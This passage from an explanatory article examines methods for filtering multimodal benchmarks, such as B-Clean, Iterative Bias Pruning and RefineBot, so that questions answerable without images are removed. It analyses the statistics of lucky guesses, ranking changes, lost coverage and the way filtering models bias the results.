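They applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. The table shows each model's accuracy with the images before and after the filter:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
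| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues present B-Clean as a fair way to compare the models used in the filtering. They warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in it.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

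MMStar, MMMU-Pro and B-Clean leave out questions that models can already answer without the image. Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning can also target questions that a model could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. It ranks questions by their bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test.

The method adapts AFLite, an algorithm for adversarial filtering (using a model to find and remove easy items). AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and has each one predict the answers to the rest. It then deletes the items that the classifiers predict most reliably and repeats the process on the remaining items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested AFLite on several datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

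On SNLI, the dataset of paired sentences, AFLite lowered the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 92.6% to 62.6%. With a random subset of the same size, RoBERTa scored 88.3%. Removing the same number of items in one pass with a single model lowered its accuracy only to 72.1%.

Brown and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Calculate the bias score of every question.
2. Stop if the highest score is no greater than a chosen threshold.
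3. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
4. Go back to the first step, unless the total deleted has reached a set limit.

Recalculating the blind score after deleting questions matters because the deletion can create a new shortcut. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, and the answer is "2" for 50 of them, "3" for 30 and "4" for 20. Always answering "2" scores 50%. If a developer deletes 40 of the questions whose answer is "2", always answering "3" scores 50% on the 60 that remain.

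AFLite's classifiers usually use the whole item, so AFLite can also remove items that are genuinely easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and people's accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. Iterative Bias Pruning uses only the text, so a simple question about a clear photograph can stay in the benchmark as long as the text doesn't give away the answer.

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a smaller version of VSI-Bench. To make it, they wrote separate rules for each question type instead of using this algorithm. The rules, which are based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

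### Questions deleted because of lucky guesses

If three models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. With five options it is 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues.

The other rules lose fewer questions to luck. The table shows what each would delete if all the models guessed independently among four options:

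| Filter | Deletes a question if | Deleted by luck | Actually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, first step | At least three of eight models are right | 32% | 48% |
| MMMU-Pro, first step | At least three of four models are right in most of ten runs | Under 0.01% | – |
| B-Clean | Any of three models is right | 58% | 74–77% |

The figure for MMMU-Pro holds if the models guess independently in each run. If each model instead made one random guess per question and repeated it in all ten runs, the rule would remove 5% of the questions by chance, still far fewer than the other two rules would.

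On MicroVQA, B-Clean deleted 77.0% of the questions. The results for the individual models help show how much they agreed about which questions were answerable. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.1%. If each model's successes were unrelated to the others', the share that all three got wrong would be

0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679 = 0.210

so B-Clean would delete 79.0%. If the models had instead agreed as much as possible, every question that one of them answered would be among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.9%, and B-Clean would delete only those.

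The second case is unrealistic because lucky guesses rarely coincide. A fairer comparison assumes that the models know the same answers from the text, as far as their scores allow, and guess independently on the rest. For MicroVQA, chance is 22.0%, the random baseline that Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, give for their benchmark. These are the results of both calculations, which use the counts of correct blind answers from Asadi and colleagues:

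| Benchmark | Deleted if models know the same answers | Actually deleted | Deleted if successes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 71.6% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 67.5% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| MicroVQA | 66.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% |

On MMMU-Pro, apart from lucky guesses, the models mostly answered the same questions correctly, which suggests that the text of those questions helps. On MicroVQA, the models had few correct answers in common. Many of the deleted questions were probably ones that a single model got right by chance, and they may well require the image.

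Running each model several times and deleting only the questions it usually answers correctly would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since a model may make the same lucky guess every time.

### Why GPT-5.1 scored below chance

When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions correctly, fewer than the 53 or so expected from random guessing. Guessing would produce 37 or fewer correct answers only about once in 100 tries.

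The more likely explanation is the way B-Clean selects questions. GPT-5.1 had answered all 240 questions incorrectly without the image. If it ignored the pictures and gave the same answers again, it would score 0%, not the 22% expected from random guessing. If it repeated its earlier answer 30% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, it would score 0.7 × 22%, or 15.4%. The 30% is only an illustration, but a modest tendency to repeat wrong answers is enough to produce the result. Chance level is therefore not a valid minimum for a model used to filter the questions.

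In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to make particular language models fail. In the two rounds of questions written to make RoBERTa-Large fail, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

The low scores on the remaining MicroVQA questions are also poor evidence that the models can't use microscope images. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 of the original questions correctly with the images, and B-Clean deleted about 661 of those, leaving about 56. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 questions correctly without the images, so at least 326 of the deleted questions were ones it got right only with the image. Such questions are the best evidence that the images helped, and B-Clean deleted at least 85% of them because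 GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them blind.

The remaining questions may also be unusually difficult. Human experts averaged 50.3% on the full benchmark. Burgess and colleagues attribute this low score to biologists specializing in different areas.

### Changes in the ranking

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM rankings after the filter was applied. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers based on the text alone had partly inflated the original rankings.

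The swap on MedXpertQA-MM means very little because Gemini 2.5 Pro led by only 0.4 points on the full benchmark, or 8 questions out of 2,000. Keeping 514 questions at random would reverse the order about four times in ten.

The change on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.0 points on the full benchmark and trailed it by 1.1 points after the filter. Keeping 428 questions at random would almost never change the difference that much, so the filter did affect the comparison. But 1.1 points is about 5 questions, well within sampling error. The result supports the conclusion that GPT-5.1's lead disappeared on these questions, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at using images.

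It also does not show why GPT-5.1's lead disappeared. The lead may have come from knowledge that GPT-5.1 could use without the images. Or GPT-5.1 may have been more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeat its wrong blind answers when it saw the images, in which case B-Clean would lower its score more. A tester could distinguish these explanations by using other models, such as Claude and Qwen, to choose which questions to remove, and then comparing GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest.

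### Comparison with random removal

When a filter deletes the questions that a model answered correctly without the image, the model's score in that same blind run must fall, so the lower score is not evidence that the filter improved the benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore compared each of their filters with deleting the same number of questions at random, which on average leaves both blind and sighted accuracy unchanged. They checked whether the filter widened the gap between sighted and blind accuracy more than random removal did.

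For VSI-Bench-Debiased, it did. These are the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates:

| Questions | Share deleted | Vision-blind gap (points) | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VSI-Bench | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
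| Iterative Bias Pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7. Ten random selections of questions gave an average gap of 12.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance does not explain the wider gap. The hand-written rules worked better than the automatic method, perhaps because the researchers already knew which patterns to look for.

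Cambrian-S, the VLM designed for spatial reasoning, had a gap of 19.2 points on the full benchmark, 26.0 on VSI-Bench-Debiased and 19.4 after random removal. The gap changed less for other models, growing by 2.2 points for InternVL3-9B and 0.5 for InternVL2.5-26B and shrinking by 0.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The two models with the largest increases also had the highest blind scores on the full benchmark. This makes sense, because deleting questions with a learnable pattern should matter most for models that have learned it.

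On MMMU, pruning did no better than random removal. Brown and colleagues deleted 100 of the 900 questions, choosing the multiple-choice questions on which a text-only model had gained most from training. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, while 1,000 random removals of 100 questions each gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8.

Despite that result, MMMU could still have many blind-solvable questions, because the ranking was based on learnable patterns and not on general knowledge. Brown and colleagues also call the test weak, because the same model's gap had hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

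Random removal shows whether the choice of questions mattered, but it does not correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a tester deletes every question that a model answered correctly in one blind run, then uses the same run to calculate the gap. Blind accuracy is then zero, and the gap looks much better than under random removal, even if the text never contained any clues. The tester should therefore measure the gap with a new blind run, preferably using a model that was not used to filter the questions.

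### Lost coverage and faulty questions

A filter can also change what a benchmark measures. VSI-Bench has questions about the direction of one object from another, at three levels of difficulty. The filtering that produced VSI-Bench-Debiased removed 85.7% of the medium questions, 68.9% of the hard ones and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the easy share of direction questions rose from 22% to 55%. Only 54 medium questions remain, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of almost 7 points. Brown and colleagues therefore released the smaller set as a separate test instead of a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not repeat their text-only training on the smaller set, so it may contain new patterns.

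Questions with errors are more likely to survive filtering. If the answer key is wrong, a model that infers the sensible answer from the text is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. Phang and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they applied AFLite to SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. Human annotators agreed less about the right labels for the items that remained, and agreement fell further when the filter used stronger models. Some of these items may be mislabeled, while others may be difficult or ambiguous. Someone should recheck the answer key after filtering, because errors make up a larger share of the remaining questions.

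### Dependence on the filtering models

Phang and colleagues filtered four text datasets with each of 18 language models in turn. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were so close that small differences changed the ranking, and the order depended on which model had done the filtering. Filtering with a model lowered that model's own rank in almost every case, often by several places, and never raised it. The researchers advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the scores of the models that filtered it.

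B-Clean filters with every model in the comparison to avoid singling one out. The filtering still does not disadvantage the models equally, because the effect on each model depends on how many questions it answered blind and how often it repeats its wrong answers.

Rewriting questions instead of deleting them preserves coverage but has a similar bias. Burgess and colleagues tried this when they turned biologists' questions into multiple-choice items for MicroVQA. Their first, simple prompt produced distractors so weak that GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions correctly without the images. They then improved the prompt and built a program called RefineBot, in which one language model answers a question and describes the strategy it used, such as ruling out a distractor from general knowledge. Another model rewrites the question and distractors so that the strategy no longer works, and a third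 checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The process repeats until the first model answers incorrectly or the program reaches a limit. The biologist who wrote the original question then checks the result.

Rewriting the questions with RefineBot lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 46.8%, a relative drop of 41%. The drop was 35% to 38% for o1, Pixtral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were not used in the rewriting. Burgess and colleagues conclude that RefineBot introduced a small bias against the models it used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered questions during the rewriting, but its accuracy fell by 37%, slightly less than Pixtral Large's, so the evidence of bias is clearer for GPT-4o.

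### Filters and newer models

A filter can remove only the questions that its models can answer, so it becomes less effective as models improve. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro with four language models, but the three models that Asadi and colleagues compared still answered 45% to 50% of its four-option version correctly without the images. After a correction for guessing, the models could answer about 26% to 33% of the questions from the text.

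Greater knowledge in newer models is only one possible reason for their blind accuracy. The original filter kept questions that two of its four models could reliably answer, so some blind-solvable questions were there from the start. The questions have also been public since 2024 and may have leaked into training data. The four-option version lacks the extra distractors that Yue and colleagues added to make guessing harder, so blind accuracy on the ten-option version could be much lower. Running the four original filtering models on the four-option version, with the same prompt, would show how much of the blind accuracy was present at the start.

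A developer can repeat B-Clean with each new generation of models, but this changes the set of questions, so scores from different rounds are not comparable. The benchmark also shrinks quickly. If ten models guessed at random, about 6% of four-option questions would remain, or roughly 100 of the 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

Asadi and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are private or regularly updated. These would limit leakage but wouldn't stop models from answering from general knowledge. Paired images give more lasting protection against both problems.
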